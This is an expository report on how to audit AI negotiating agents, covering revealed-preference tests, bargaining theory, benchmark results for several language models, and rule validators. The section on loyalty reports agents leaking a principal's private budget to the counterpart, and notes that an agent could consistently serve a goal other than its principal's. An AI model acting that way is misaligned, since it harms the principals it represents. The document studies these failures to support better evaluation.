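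With AI agents, a more promising approach is to study the planner where the goal is known. A tester can write the goal into the prompt, record the mistakes the agent makes, and use that record to interpret what the same agent does for a real principal. This assumes that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. That seems reasonable if the test resembles the real task, but observing the real negotiations cannot confirm it.

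### What repeated choices can show

Economists can conclude more from choices because they assume that a bundle of goods is worth the same to a buyer whatever the prices are, and that more is better. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer assumes neither, so it cannot rule out an agent that wants bolts on Mondays and nuts on Tuesdays. Under the economists' assumptions, an agent's repeated choices can contradict the claim that it is maximising anything.

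Suppose that on occasion t the agent faces prices pₜ and buys the bundle xₜ, at a cost of pₜ·xₜ. If another bundle xₛ would have cost no more, the agent could have had it and passed it up. Economists then say that xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ. These comparisons can be chained: if x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, and x₂ to x₃, then x₁ is revealed preferred to x₃. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that

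if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

In words, when the agent bought the less preferred bundle, the preferred one must not have been strictly cheaper. Here is an agent that violates the axiom with just two purchases:

| Prices of the two goods | Bundle bought | Cost of (2, 0) | Cost of (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |

In the first purchase, the agent spent 4 on two units of the first good. It could have bought four units of the second good for the same money, which is more than the two in (0, 2), so it must strictly prefer (2, 0) to (0, 2). By the same reasoning, the second purchase shows that it strictly prefers (0, 2) to (2, 0). No utility function for which more is better fits both choices.

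Afriat's theorem, from 1967, shows that GARP is exactly the right test. For any finite set of purchases, the following three statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0 such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of occasions.
3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget.

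In the second statement, uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth on that occasion. A computer can check these inequalities directly. In the example they become u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using theorems of this kind to test language models. The theorems are attractive because they give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for rationality. If a model's choices pass, no further test of the same choices can show them to be irrational in this sense. The test also requires no answer key, since the model's own choices are the only data. However, passing doesn't identify the agent's utility function, because many usually fit the same choices. The test also can't detect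 irrationality from a single observation, which always passes.

GARP gives only a yes or a no, and a trivial slip counts as much as a gross one. The usual measure of how serious a violation is, the critical cost efficiency index, counts xₜ as revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent:

pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ.

Lowering e first discards the comparisons in which the rejected bundle cost nearly as much as the agent spent. The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains (strictly, the upper limit of such values), so a consistent agent scores 1. In the example, each rejected bundle cost half of what the agent spent, so the contradiction remains for every e above 0.5. The index is therefore 0.5, a very poor score.

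The index misses some violations of GARP. For example, an agent that buys (2, 0) at prices (1, 1) and (0, 2) at prices (1, 2) violates GARP, but the two bundles cost the same in the first purchase, so the slightest reduction in e removes that comparison and the index is still 1. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids such ties if the agent spends its whole budget. Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistency. In the worked example, a trader could buy each bundle for 2 where it is cheap and sell it to the agent for 4 where it is expensive, making 4 on sales of 8.

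### Tests made for bargaining

Unlike a shop, a negotiation has no price list to show what else an agent could have chosen. When an agent accepts an offer of 70, an observer learns that it preferred 70 to continuing to negotiate, but not what it expected to get by continuing. The available deals also depended on the other side. Testing a theory of bargaining therefore requires different data from testing a theory of how shoppers choose.

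In *Learning from a Piece of Pie*, Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2012) worked out what an observer must see to refute the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose two parties share 90. If each values money one for one and gets nothing without a deal, Nash's rule gives them 45 each. Seeing the first party get 30 and the second get 60 would not refute the rule, because that split fits exactly if the second party would get 30 more than the first without a deal. It also fits if neither would get anything without a deal and the first party's utility is the square root of its money, while the second still values money one for one.

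This flexibility has no limit when the observer knows nothing about the no-deal values. In a working-paper version with nearly the same title, Chiappori and Donni (2006) prove that any pattern of agreed shares is compatible with Nash bargaining. They suppose that each party's no-deal value equaled what it got from the deal. The observed deal is then the only one that both could accept, so Nash's rule must select it. The same is true of every other rule that leaves no party worse off than it would be without a deal, so the problem isn't specific to Nash.

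To make the theory refutable, the observer needs many outcomes, with the size of the pie and the parties' circumstances varying between them. Two further conditions do most of the work. The no-deal values must not depend on the size of the pie. And each party needs at least one observable circumstance that affects only its own utility or no-deal value, such as a rival offer to the seller or the amount of stock the buyer has left. At Nash's solution,

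U₁′ / (U₁ − T₁) = U₂′ / (U₂ − T₂),

where Uᵢ is party i's utility from its share, Uᵢ′ is the utility of a little more, and Tᵢ is its no-deal value. Under these conditions (and some smoothness), two predictions follow:

- When the pie grows by 1, each party's share must grow, by less than 1.
- The seller's circumstance can affect the buyer's share only through the seller's side of the equation. Suppose the seller's rival offer improves and the pie grows just enough to leave the buyer's share unchanged. If the seller's share rises by 4 when the buyer has plenty of stock, it must also rise by 4, from the same starting point, when the buyer has run out.

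Under these assumptions, data that violate either prediction refute Nash bargaining, but satisfying both does not establish it. Rules that maximise the total gain or equalise the gains also satisfy the second prediction, though Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule does not. The method also assumes that deals are Pareto-efficient, and whether they are is often what a principal most wants to know.

AI agents suit this kind of test better than the households and trade unions economists usually apply it to. A tester can run the same two agents hundreds of times, changing only the amount to be divided or one side's outside offer, instead of waiting for those changes to occur naturally. But this tests a type of agent under controlled conditions, so an outsider still could not tell from the results whether a particular deal was sound.

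### How consistent language models are

Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend in four kinds of task and found average efficiency indices above 0.997, higher than those of people in comparable experiments. The tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which makes contradictory choices less likely. Comparison with random choice helps show whether a high score is meaningful. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), all four models tested scored significantly higher than simulated agents that chose at random.

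The most detailed of the newer tests is by Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked twelve models, without letting them reason first, to choose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). They varied the menus to test one requirement at a time. Does the model choose a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk? Do its rankings of three portfolios ever go round in a circle? Do its odds of choosing one portfolio over another stay the same when a clearly worse third option joins the menu? They also estimated each model's risk aversion β by assuming a utility of

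V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The table gives the results for seven of the models. A score of 1 is perfect on the three tests.

| Model | Picks the clearly better option | No circular rankings | Unaffected by a worse third option | Risk aversion β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
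| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |

The models rank options well but are sensitive to how a menu presents them. When the two options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Buchanan and Foster regard this as harmless, since either choice gives the same portfolio, and they find that a worse third option changes a model's choice only when the model is nearly indifferent. That is reasonable, but they averaged each menu with its mirror image before testing the rankings, whereas an agent in a live negotiation sees its options in only one order. A counterpart that controls the order, or adds a decoy, might tip a close decision.

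Results are worse when the options are not numbers. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B, as it should. The study used 100 ladders, each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. Models chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passes on one ladder and one alternative if it never chooses the ladder's statement less often as the statement improves. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time with reasoning off and 58.6% with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, while Nano rose from 25.3% to 58.2%.

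The criterion is strict, since a dip from 0.50 to 0.48 counts as a failure. The statements also describe many kinds of outcomes, not commercial terms. Still, the same check would be easy to run on a negotiating agent. If it accepts an offer, it should also accept that offer with a longer warranty. I would have guessed that such failures are rare when price is the only term, and Buchanan and Foster's results suggest the same, but they could be more common in contracts with many qualitative terms.

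None of these scores can be assumed to hold in a new setting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that giving a model a specialist role, such as economist, substantially reduces its compliance with GARP. Firms commonly give a negotiating agent a role, so they would need to test it in that role.

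### An agent can be consistent and disloyal

Suppose a principal does not specify an attitude to risk, and an agent must choose between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and one with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that Qwen 3 (8B) would lean towards the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 (8B) towards the safer one. Both models rank portfolios almost without contradiction, but at most one of them would be doing what the principal wants.

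Consistency tests can't detect whether an agent is pursuing its principal's goals, because they check only whether some utility function fits the agent's choices. A purchasing agent that always favoured the supplier with the highest profit margin would pass them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives the principal a utility function u and the agent a different one, v. Both maximise expected utility, but they can rank the same actions differently. Andrews warns that a model may satisfy every axiom while its beliefs and goals are terrible.

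Loyalty needs its own test, and that test has to start from the principal's interests. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, built one with 10,298 cases, part of which concern bargaining. The agent gets some facts that it needs to share and others, such as the principal's budget, that the other side could exploit. A second model, which has never seen the private facts, then tries to reconstruct them from the agent's reply. The leakage score is

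L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is how far the second model recovered fact i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is 1, 2 or 3 according to how damaging the disclosure would be. If an agent reveals a budget (weight 3) completely and a move-in date (weight 1) not at all, L is 0.75. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation. An agent could do that in every negotiation and remain entirely consistent. Training helped: it cut leakage per reply by 31 to 44 percentage points in models with 8 billion parameters. But Huang and colleagues could train and score the models only because each case specified which facts the principal would want to protect.

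### Asking the principal

The most direct way to learn what a principal wants is to ask, as Anthropic did in the interviews for Project Deal. An interviewer can ask for weights and a walk-away point, or offer the principal pairs of packages and infer the weights from the choices. Suppose the first agent's principal prefers 60 units of A and 20 of B to 40 units of A and 50 of B. If every unit of A has the same value, and likewise for B, then 20 units of A are worth more to this principal than 30 of B, so a unit of A is worth more than 1.5 times as much as a unit of B. Each further answer narrows the range of possible weights, and GARP or a similar test can show whether the answers are consistent.

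People do not always have settled answers about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes the values people report, and that the last digits of a social security number, though irrelevant, changed what people would pay for goods. This is a particular problem for reservation values, because a principal who has just seen a list price may name a different limit from one who has not. As Buchanan and Foster point out, a principal cannot foresee every choice that will come up, so the agent will fill some gaps with its own defaults. They also show that fine-tuning can precisely set a model's attitude to risk, but this is useful only if the chosen attitude is the right one.

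Errors at this stage carry into every later check. Suppose someone reverses the first principal's weights from the original example, which are 2 for A and 1 for B. Both parties now appear to value A at 1 and B at 2, every full division appears to be worth 300 in total, and the even split passes as efficient and fair. A solver will find no better deal, although the parties could have had 200 each instead of 150. If the principal also forgets to mention the outside offer worth 160, the even split passes as individually rational too.

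Acting on wrong weights can be worse than not checking. If the record wrongly lists a weight of 1 for A and 3 for B, Nash's rule selects a deal that gives the first agent 75 units of B and no A. The deal is worth 225 to the agent's principal under the recorded weights but only 75 under the true ones, which is half as much as the even split.

However, some verdicts hold despite quite large errors. Given the second party's weights, the set of Pareto-efficient divisions is the same whenever the first party values A at more than half as much as B. The single answer about packages above is enough to establish this, so an auditor could reject the even split without learning the exact weights. The size of the joint surplus and the Nash product are more sensitive to errors because they depend on the actual numbers. A sensible precaution is to repeat each check across all the weights that fit the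 principal's answers and rely only on verdicts that hold for all of them.

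## What should a deal be compared with when each side hides information?

Suppose an auditor learns what both parties wanted, but only after the talks have ended. A seller needed at least 40 for a machine, a buyer would have paid up to 60, and their agents failed to agree. The auditor can see that any price between 40 and 60 would have helped both sides, so the agents missed a surplus of 20. Neither agent could see this during the talks. The seller's agent had to name a price without knowing whether the buyer's limit was 60 or 100, and the price that earns the most on average across such buyers will be too high for some of them.

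Economists use the term "first-best" for the largest surplus the parties could reach if nothing were hidden. AgenticPay's maximum joint surplus and the 400 in the example with two goods are both first-best figures. Comparing a deal with the first-best is fair when the parties have no reason to hide anything. When they do have a reason, even two flawless negotiators may fall short of it, so an auditor who treats every shortfall as a mistake will blame agents for losses that nobody could have avoided.

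### Why some worthwhile deals have to fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that such losses are unavoidable even in a very simple setting. A seller can part with an item at a cost c, and a buyer values it at v. Their theorem has four conditions:

- c and v are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval (formally, it has positive probability density throughout).
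- The two intervals overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense.
- Each party knows its own number, but only the odds for the other's.
- Both parties care only about their average gain in money.

Under these conditions, no rules of negotiation can ensure that the item changes hands exactly when v exceeds c and also meet three other requirements. The first is that the rules are incentive-compatible, meaning that each party does best by reporting its true number if the other does. The second is that neither party, knowing its own number, expects to lose by taking part. The third is that no outsider puts in money.

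The theorem covers every form of bargaining, including long conversations between eloquent agents. For any negotiation, and any pair of strategies in it that are best replies to each other, a mediator could ask both parties for their true numbers in confidence, work out what those strategies would have led to, and carry out that result. Neither party would gain by lying to the mediator, because lying would amount to switching to a strategy that does no better in the original negotiation. So if honest reporting to a mediator can't achieve full efficiency, no conversation can either.

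To see why it can't, imagine that the mediator wants a sale whenever v exceeds c. If the buyer's report affects the price it pays, the buyer will understate its value. The mediator can prevent this by charging the lowest value the buyer could have reported and still got the item, which is the seller's cost. For the same reason, the mediator has to pay the seller the highest cost it could have reported, which is the buyer's value. If c is 60 and v is 100, the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 100. Each party has to gain the whole surplus of 40 to stay honest, but the sale creates only 40 in total, so the mediator loses 40.

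Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest average subsidy that would make fully efficient trade possible. When c and v are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, this subsidy is 1/6, which equals the average surplus from the trade. Without a subsidy, only the risk of losing the deal stops a party from exaggerating, and that risk exists only if some worthwhile deals fail.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose cost is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. At a fixed price of 2, they trade only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, which is the only case where the buyer values the item above the seller's cost. A fixed price also works if the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest possible cost. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade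 efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. An earlier draft of that paper lists several proofs that the efficiency loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows. A firm that haggles with a single supplier over a routine purchase is probably close to the theorem's conditions, while one that can invite fifty bids is not.

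### Splitting the difference

Myerson and Satterthwaite apply their result to a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had analysed. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no sale.

Honesty doesn't pay in this game. Against a seller that always asks for exactly its cost, a buyer with a value of 0.8 gains 0.16 on average by bidding 0.8, and 0.21 by bidding 0.53. The lower bid loses the sellers with costs between 0.53 and 0.8 but gets a better price from the rest. Sellers have the same reason to ask for more than their cost. The two sides' strategies are best replies to each other when

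- seller's ask = (2/3)c + 1/4
- buyer's bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

We can check the buyer's side. The seller's asks are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it buys from a few more sellers, whose asks are right at b, and gains v − b from each. It also pays half the increase to every seller it would have bought from anyway, and their number is proportional to b − 1/4. The two effects balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives the formula above.

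The bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4, so all sales with a smaller gain fail. Write d for the gap v − c. Gaps of size d occur with density 1 − d, so the average surplus is

- with full information: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6
- in equilibrium: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

The equilibrium therefore achieves 27/32 of the first-best, or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no equilibrium of any other voluntary bargaining game does better with these values, so an auditor can't reasonably expect rational parties to reach 100%.

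If the machine's possible values range from 0 to 100, the seller that needs 40 asks for 51.7 and the buyer with a limit of 60 bids 48.3. They don't trade and so miss a gain of 20, although neither has made a mistake. The seller could have made this sale by asking for 48, but a seller that follows that policy earns less on average, because it gets a lower price from every buyer who would have paid more.

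Counting missed deals makes the agents look even worse. The table compares four ways of trading when costs and values are spread evenly.

| How the parties trade | Worthwhile deals closed | Share of first-best surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Sale whenever value exceeds cost (impossible without a subsidy) | 100% | 100% |
| Splitting the difference, with the strategies above | 56% | 84% |
| One side, chosen by coin toss, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer | 50% | 75% |
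| Fixed price of 1/2 | 50% | 75% |

The best possible negotiators miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, though these are the least valuable ones. Trading at the fixed price is also a second equilibrium of the split-the-difference game. If every buyer whose value is at least 1/2 bids exactly 1/2, a seller can do no better than ask for 1/2 or stay out. So even a missed gain of 0.4 doesn't prove that an agent bargained badly, because it may have been following a worse equilibrium.

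The attainable share also changes with the market. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best possible rules always secure at least half of the first-best, and that for some distributions of costs and values they secure no more than half. A pair of agents that realises 60% of the first-best could therefore be close to the best attainable result in one market and well short of it in another. Coin-toss offers are a simpler substitute for the best rules, which can be complicated, and *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) tightens the bounds on how much they can lose in the worst case.

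### Agents that close more deals than theory allows

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a price, with neither told anything about the other's price limit. The agents traded in about 92% of cases, which appeared to exceed the theoretical upper bound of around 74% that the researchers took from related models of rational bargaining.

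The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 74% comes from research on the share of surplus that rules can guarantee under every distribution of values, so it reflects an unusually difficult distribution. It isn't a limit on how often agents can trade in an ordinary case. Agents can capture at most 84% of the surplus when values are evenly spread, and close to 100% when buyers nearly always value the goods far above their cost.

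More importantly, the limit applies only to agents that each do the best they can for their own principal. Two agents that keep conceding until they reach the worst terms their principals would accept will close every worthwhile deal, given enough rounds, much as the simple 30% program did in TERMS-Bench. But each principal would earn more, at the other's expense, with an agent that conceded less. So if a pair of agents consistently beats the best attainable equilibrium, at least one of them probably concedes too much.

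*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with private limits on both sides. Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, played 15,000 negotiations over listed products, a third of which had no price acceptable to both sides. For the rest, the paper measures efficiency by the share that ended in a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem suggests that good negotiators should not score 100% on this measure, and the paper mentions the theorem as context for the gains that even its strongest agents missed.

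However, their results also show that the theorem can't account for every missed deal. A buyer that bids lower in the game of splitting the difference gets a better price but closes fewer deals. If the models had differed only in how hard they bargained, those with the largest share of the surplus should have closed the fewest deals. But the model with the largest share also had the highest deal rate. It opened far above cost and then conceded steadily. The most accommodating buyer had the lowest share and the lowest deal rate. The weaker models evidently made mistakes that led to both worse prices and fewer deals.

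A poor standard for judging deals does more damage when developers train agents on it. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate good negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them reach deals less often. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward, then raised the deal rates again but eroded the gains in share. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish rationally walking away from accepting a bad deal.

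### Equilibrium as the yardstick

A deal can also be compared with what rational agents would do with the same information, instead of with the first-best. For negotiations that last several rounds, this benchmark is usually a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a plan for each party, covering what to offer and accept at every point, and each party's beliefs about what the other side is hiding. Given those beliefs, each plan must be the best reply to the other from every point onwards. The parties must also update their beliefs by the rules of probability whenever the other side's moves reveal something.

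*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu, July 2026) uses this benchmark. In the paper, a seller produces goods for 30 each and a buyer resells them for 60. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment, alternating offers for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (80 units on average) or low (40), and the seller thinks both are equally likely. The best order is 80 units when demand is high, which creates a surplus of about 2,161, and 40 units when demand is low, which creates a surplus of about 961.

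A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that its demand is low, since the seller would then settle for less money. In equilibrium, if the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts the offer at once, while a low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. When the buyer is impatient, a low-demand buyer may also have to order slightly fewer than 40 units to show that its demand is low, because a high-demand buyer would lose more by ordering so little. If the buyer opens, its first offer reveals whether its demand is high or low, and the seller accepts. Equilibrium negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average across all conditions.

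The division of the surplus depends on how costly it is to wait. Suppose each round of delay reduces the buyer's gain to a fraction δ_B of what it was and the seller's to δ_S. With nothing hidden, a buyer that opens offers the seller exactly what it could get by refusing and making the next offer itself. The buyer's share is then

(1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B δ_S).

The buyer gets 53% if both fractions are 0.9, but 16% if its own fraction falls to 0.4. Hidden demand shifts these figures somewhat, but bargaining power still comes mainly from patience.

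Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations. In the core set of 2,160, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played against itself. They sorted the models into flagship, mid-tier and baseline (older-generation models such as GPT-4o-mini).

| Agents | Agreement | Rounds | Share of first-best surplus | Share left after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
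| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The equilibrium reaches nearly all of the first-best here because Myerson and Satterthwaite's obstacle is absent. Both sides know that trade is worthwhile whether demand is high or low, and only the buyer has private information. The missing 4.6 percentage points are therefore a real failure whether we compare with the equilibrium or the first-best. Of these, 2.9 points came from ordering the wrong quantity, 1.1 from failed talks and 0.6 from contracts that lost one party money.

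The verdict on speed is much less certain. Liang and Xu told the agents that each extra round would cut their gains to between 40% and 90% of what they were, depending on the condition. At those rates, delay destroys a large part of the surplus (25% to 39% is missing in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 21% to 34%). But two programs can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu call the discounted figures a stress test. If a firm's agents finish in a minute, three rounds are as good as one. Delay does matter to a firm where a manager has to approve every offer, and counting it changes the ranking of the models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max realised 98.7% of the surplus before delay was counted and 50.8% after, the lowest of all nine. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, did best after delay, at 79.3%.

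The agents also divided the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium predicts. A very impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40% of the surplus, when the equilibrium share is about 13%. A patient buyer facing a very impatient seller got 71%, when the equilibrium share is 91%. An auditor who cares about equal gains would welcome this, but the patient party's principal would not, because its agent gave up more than a fifth of its predicted share.

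### When the counterpart isn't rational

An agent's task is to do well against the counterpart it actually meets, but an equilibrium strategy is the best reply only to a counterpart that also plays its equilibrium strategy. Myerson and Satterthwaite limit their conclusions to traders who use "rational equilibrium strategies". Suppose two parties divide 100, and each round of delay shrinks both sides' gains by 10%. In equilibrium, the side that proposes first offers the other 47. That offer gives away 26 more than necessary if the other side is a program that accepts anything above 20, and it earns nothing if the other side walks away from anything less than an even split.

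When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, the buyer's equilibrium share of the surplus averaged 45.2%. GPT-5.2 came closest to this as a buyer, with 54.7%. Gemini 3 Pro was furthest away, with 66.7%, so it would rank last if we scored buyers by how closely they followed the equilibrium, even though it earned the most for its principal. It also did best as a seller. Its advantage came from aggressive opening offers to opponents that didn't push back hard enough.

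A benchmark policy computed against the counterpart's actual rules, as in TERMS-Bench, avoids the problem, but the evaluator has to know those rules. Real counterparts don't publish their rules, and the rules change. An agent tuned to exploit one soft opponent may do badly against the next one, and opponents may learn to exploit a soft agent. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the other flagships. This weakness was not obvious when it negotiated with itself, because both sides shared it. The equilibrium is more useful for showing where an agent is exploitable than for ranking agents by earnings.

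It also requires the evaluator to specify the odds of every hidden value, the cost of delay and the order of moves. Deng and colleagues point out that when agents know nothing about each other, the game isn't defined well enough for theory to predict a result. They could compare results with theory directly only by telling both agents both limits. The seller's share of the gap between the limits then stayed roughly constant as they varied the seller's cost, as theory predicts. There may also be several equilibria. Liang and Xu derived and verified their own equilibrium for the negotiations that the buyer opens, but they don't claim it is the only one.

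### Which verdicts depend on the yardstick

An evaluator can also compare the agents' deals with those that a simple concession rule reaches in the same negotiations, or with those that people reach. Both comparisons are easier and need no theory of rational play. Each comparison requires different information, and a poor score means something different in each case.

| Yardstick | What the evaluator has to know | What a shortfall may mean |
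|---|---|---|
| First-best | Both parties' true values | A mistake, or a loss that hidden information made unavoidable |
| Equilibrium | The odds of each hidden value, the cost of delay and the rules | A mistake, or a sensible reply to an irrational counterpart |
| Simple concession rule | The agent's own limit, and how the rule does in the same talks | The agent adds nothing to a few lines of code |
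| Human results | How comparable people did on the same task | The agent bargains worse than people, who also make mistakes |

The concession rule is the easiest baseline to beat, so an agent has the least excuse for losing to it. Comparing agents with it also shows when a measure is too easy, as it did for the closing rate in TERMS-Bench.

A firm can use human results to decide whether to replace its negotiators, but human performance isn't an upper limit. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Green and Plunkett, who trained software on past eBay negotiations and found that it did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. People aren't an especially low standard either, since Liang and Xu cite experiments by Davis and Hyndman in which people with private information agreed at high rates and with little delay. No people played Liang and Xu's game, so we can't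 tell whether three rounds would be slow by human standards.

The choice of benchmark matters most for a verdict of "too few deals", which can be right when judged against the first-best and wrong when judged against the equilibrium, as it is for the strategies in the game of splitting the difference. The first-best is a poor pass mark for a single negotiation, but it works well for comparing two agents on identical negotiations, because the unavoidable part of the loss is the same for both. It also works well in cases like the supply-chain game, where the parties know that a deal is worthwhile.

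### Contracts that lose money

Some deals are irrational whatever they are compared with. Liang and Xu told both agents not to accept a contract with a negative expected profit, and gave them the formula for calculating it. Yet one side or the other had a negative expected profit in 19.2% of baseline models' agreements, 0.6% of mid-tier models' and 0.0% of flagships'. Hidden information doesn't excuse these deals, because each agent had all the numbers it needed to calculate its own side's profit.

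One buyer with low demand offered 2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left "a small profit margin". It would only break even if it sold every unit at 60. Because demand varies, its expected revenue was about 2,161, for an expected loss of 239. One seller offered 45 units for 900 and said that this covered its costs, which were 1,350. Of the 138 loss-making contracts, 109 involved a buyer that overestimated its revenue and 29 a seller that got its costs wrong. The buyer's calculation was harder, since a seller only has to multiply the quantity by 30.

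The failures were concentrated in the two models that don't reason at length before answering. GPT-4o-mini accepted loss-making contracts in 36.2% of its agreements and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one baseline model that does reason. The two worst models were also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from general progress. Bergemann and colleagues found lower rates in their price-only negotiations. Where no acceptable price existed, sellers accepted a losing deal in 0% (o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of cases, and buyers in at most 0.4%.

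Liang and Xu conclude that firms using baseline models must have software check both parties' profit before a contract takes effect, and that stronger models need only lighter monitoring. The first recommendation is clearly right, but the evidence for the second is weaker than it looks. None of the flagships' 720 agreements in the core block lost money, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%. When flagships from different companies negotiated with each other, 3 of the 1,440 contracts lost money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. At that rate, a firm that signs 10,000 contracts a year would have about 20 that lose money.

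A profit check takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to reserve it for weak models. The value of human review depends much more on how often the agents fail. Obtaining the inputs for a profit check is harder than running it. The seller's check requires only its unit cost and the terms, but the buyer's requires a demand forecast, which the buyer is hiding from the seller. Each principal therefore has to check its own side, or both have to trust an intermediary with their figures.

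## What does a rule validator catch, and what does it let through?

The profit check that Liang and Xu recommend is a simple rule validator, a program that tests proposals against fixed conditions and blocks those that fail. A validator can also test every message during the talks and stop offers that break a rule before they reach the other side. It is predictable and takes few resources to run because it needs no theory of bargaining and no guess about what the counterpart wants. But passing only means that a proposal broke none of the rules.

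Albayaydh and Zhao designed a validator in August 2026 for the messaging standards that many agents already use. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which more than 150 organisations have adopted, lets one agent find another, hand it tasks and negotiate with it. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects an agent to its tools. These standards govern how messages travel, so a ruinous offer in the right format still gets through. The validator is a program between the two agents that reads each message before passing it on.

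### From message to verdict

Take an agent that has to buy 300 filters on a budget of 1,200. Another supplier has already offered the same filters at 3.90 each, so the agent should pay no more than that.

A validator first has to identify what the agent is offering, which is hard when the offer is in free text. Albayaydh and Zhao's program searched conversations for a stated division and the word ACCEPT, and it counted agreements in 27 of 30 trials for one of their models. When they read the other three trials, they found that two were real agreements. In one, the agent had agreed without using the required word, and in the other it had put the word on the wrong line. In the third trial, an agent had accepted its own counteroffer. The corrected agreement rate was about 97%, while an earlier run with a faultier parser had given 70%. In a real purchase, a missed acceptance could leave only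 one of the two firms believing that they have a contract.

A safer design has the agent put its binding terms in a structured block and use the free text for persuasion. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated business, the block contains the action, product, price and quantity. An acceptance must match the supplier's last offer, and the simulation charges the agreed price even if the text mentions a different one. This removes the ambiguity for the software, but a manager who reads only the text could still mistake the terms.

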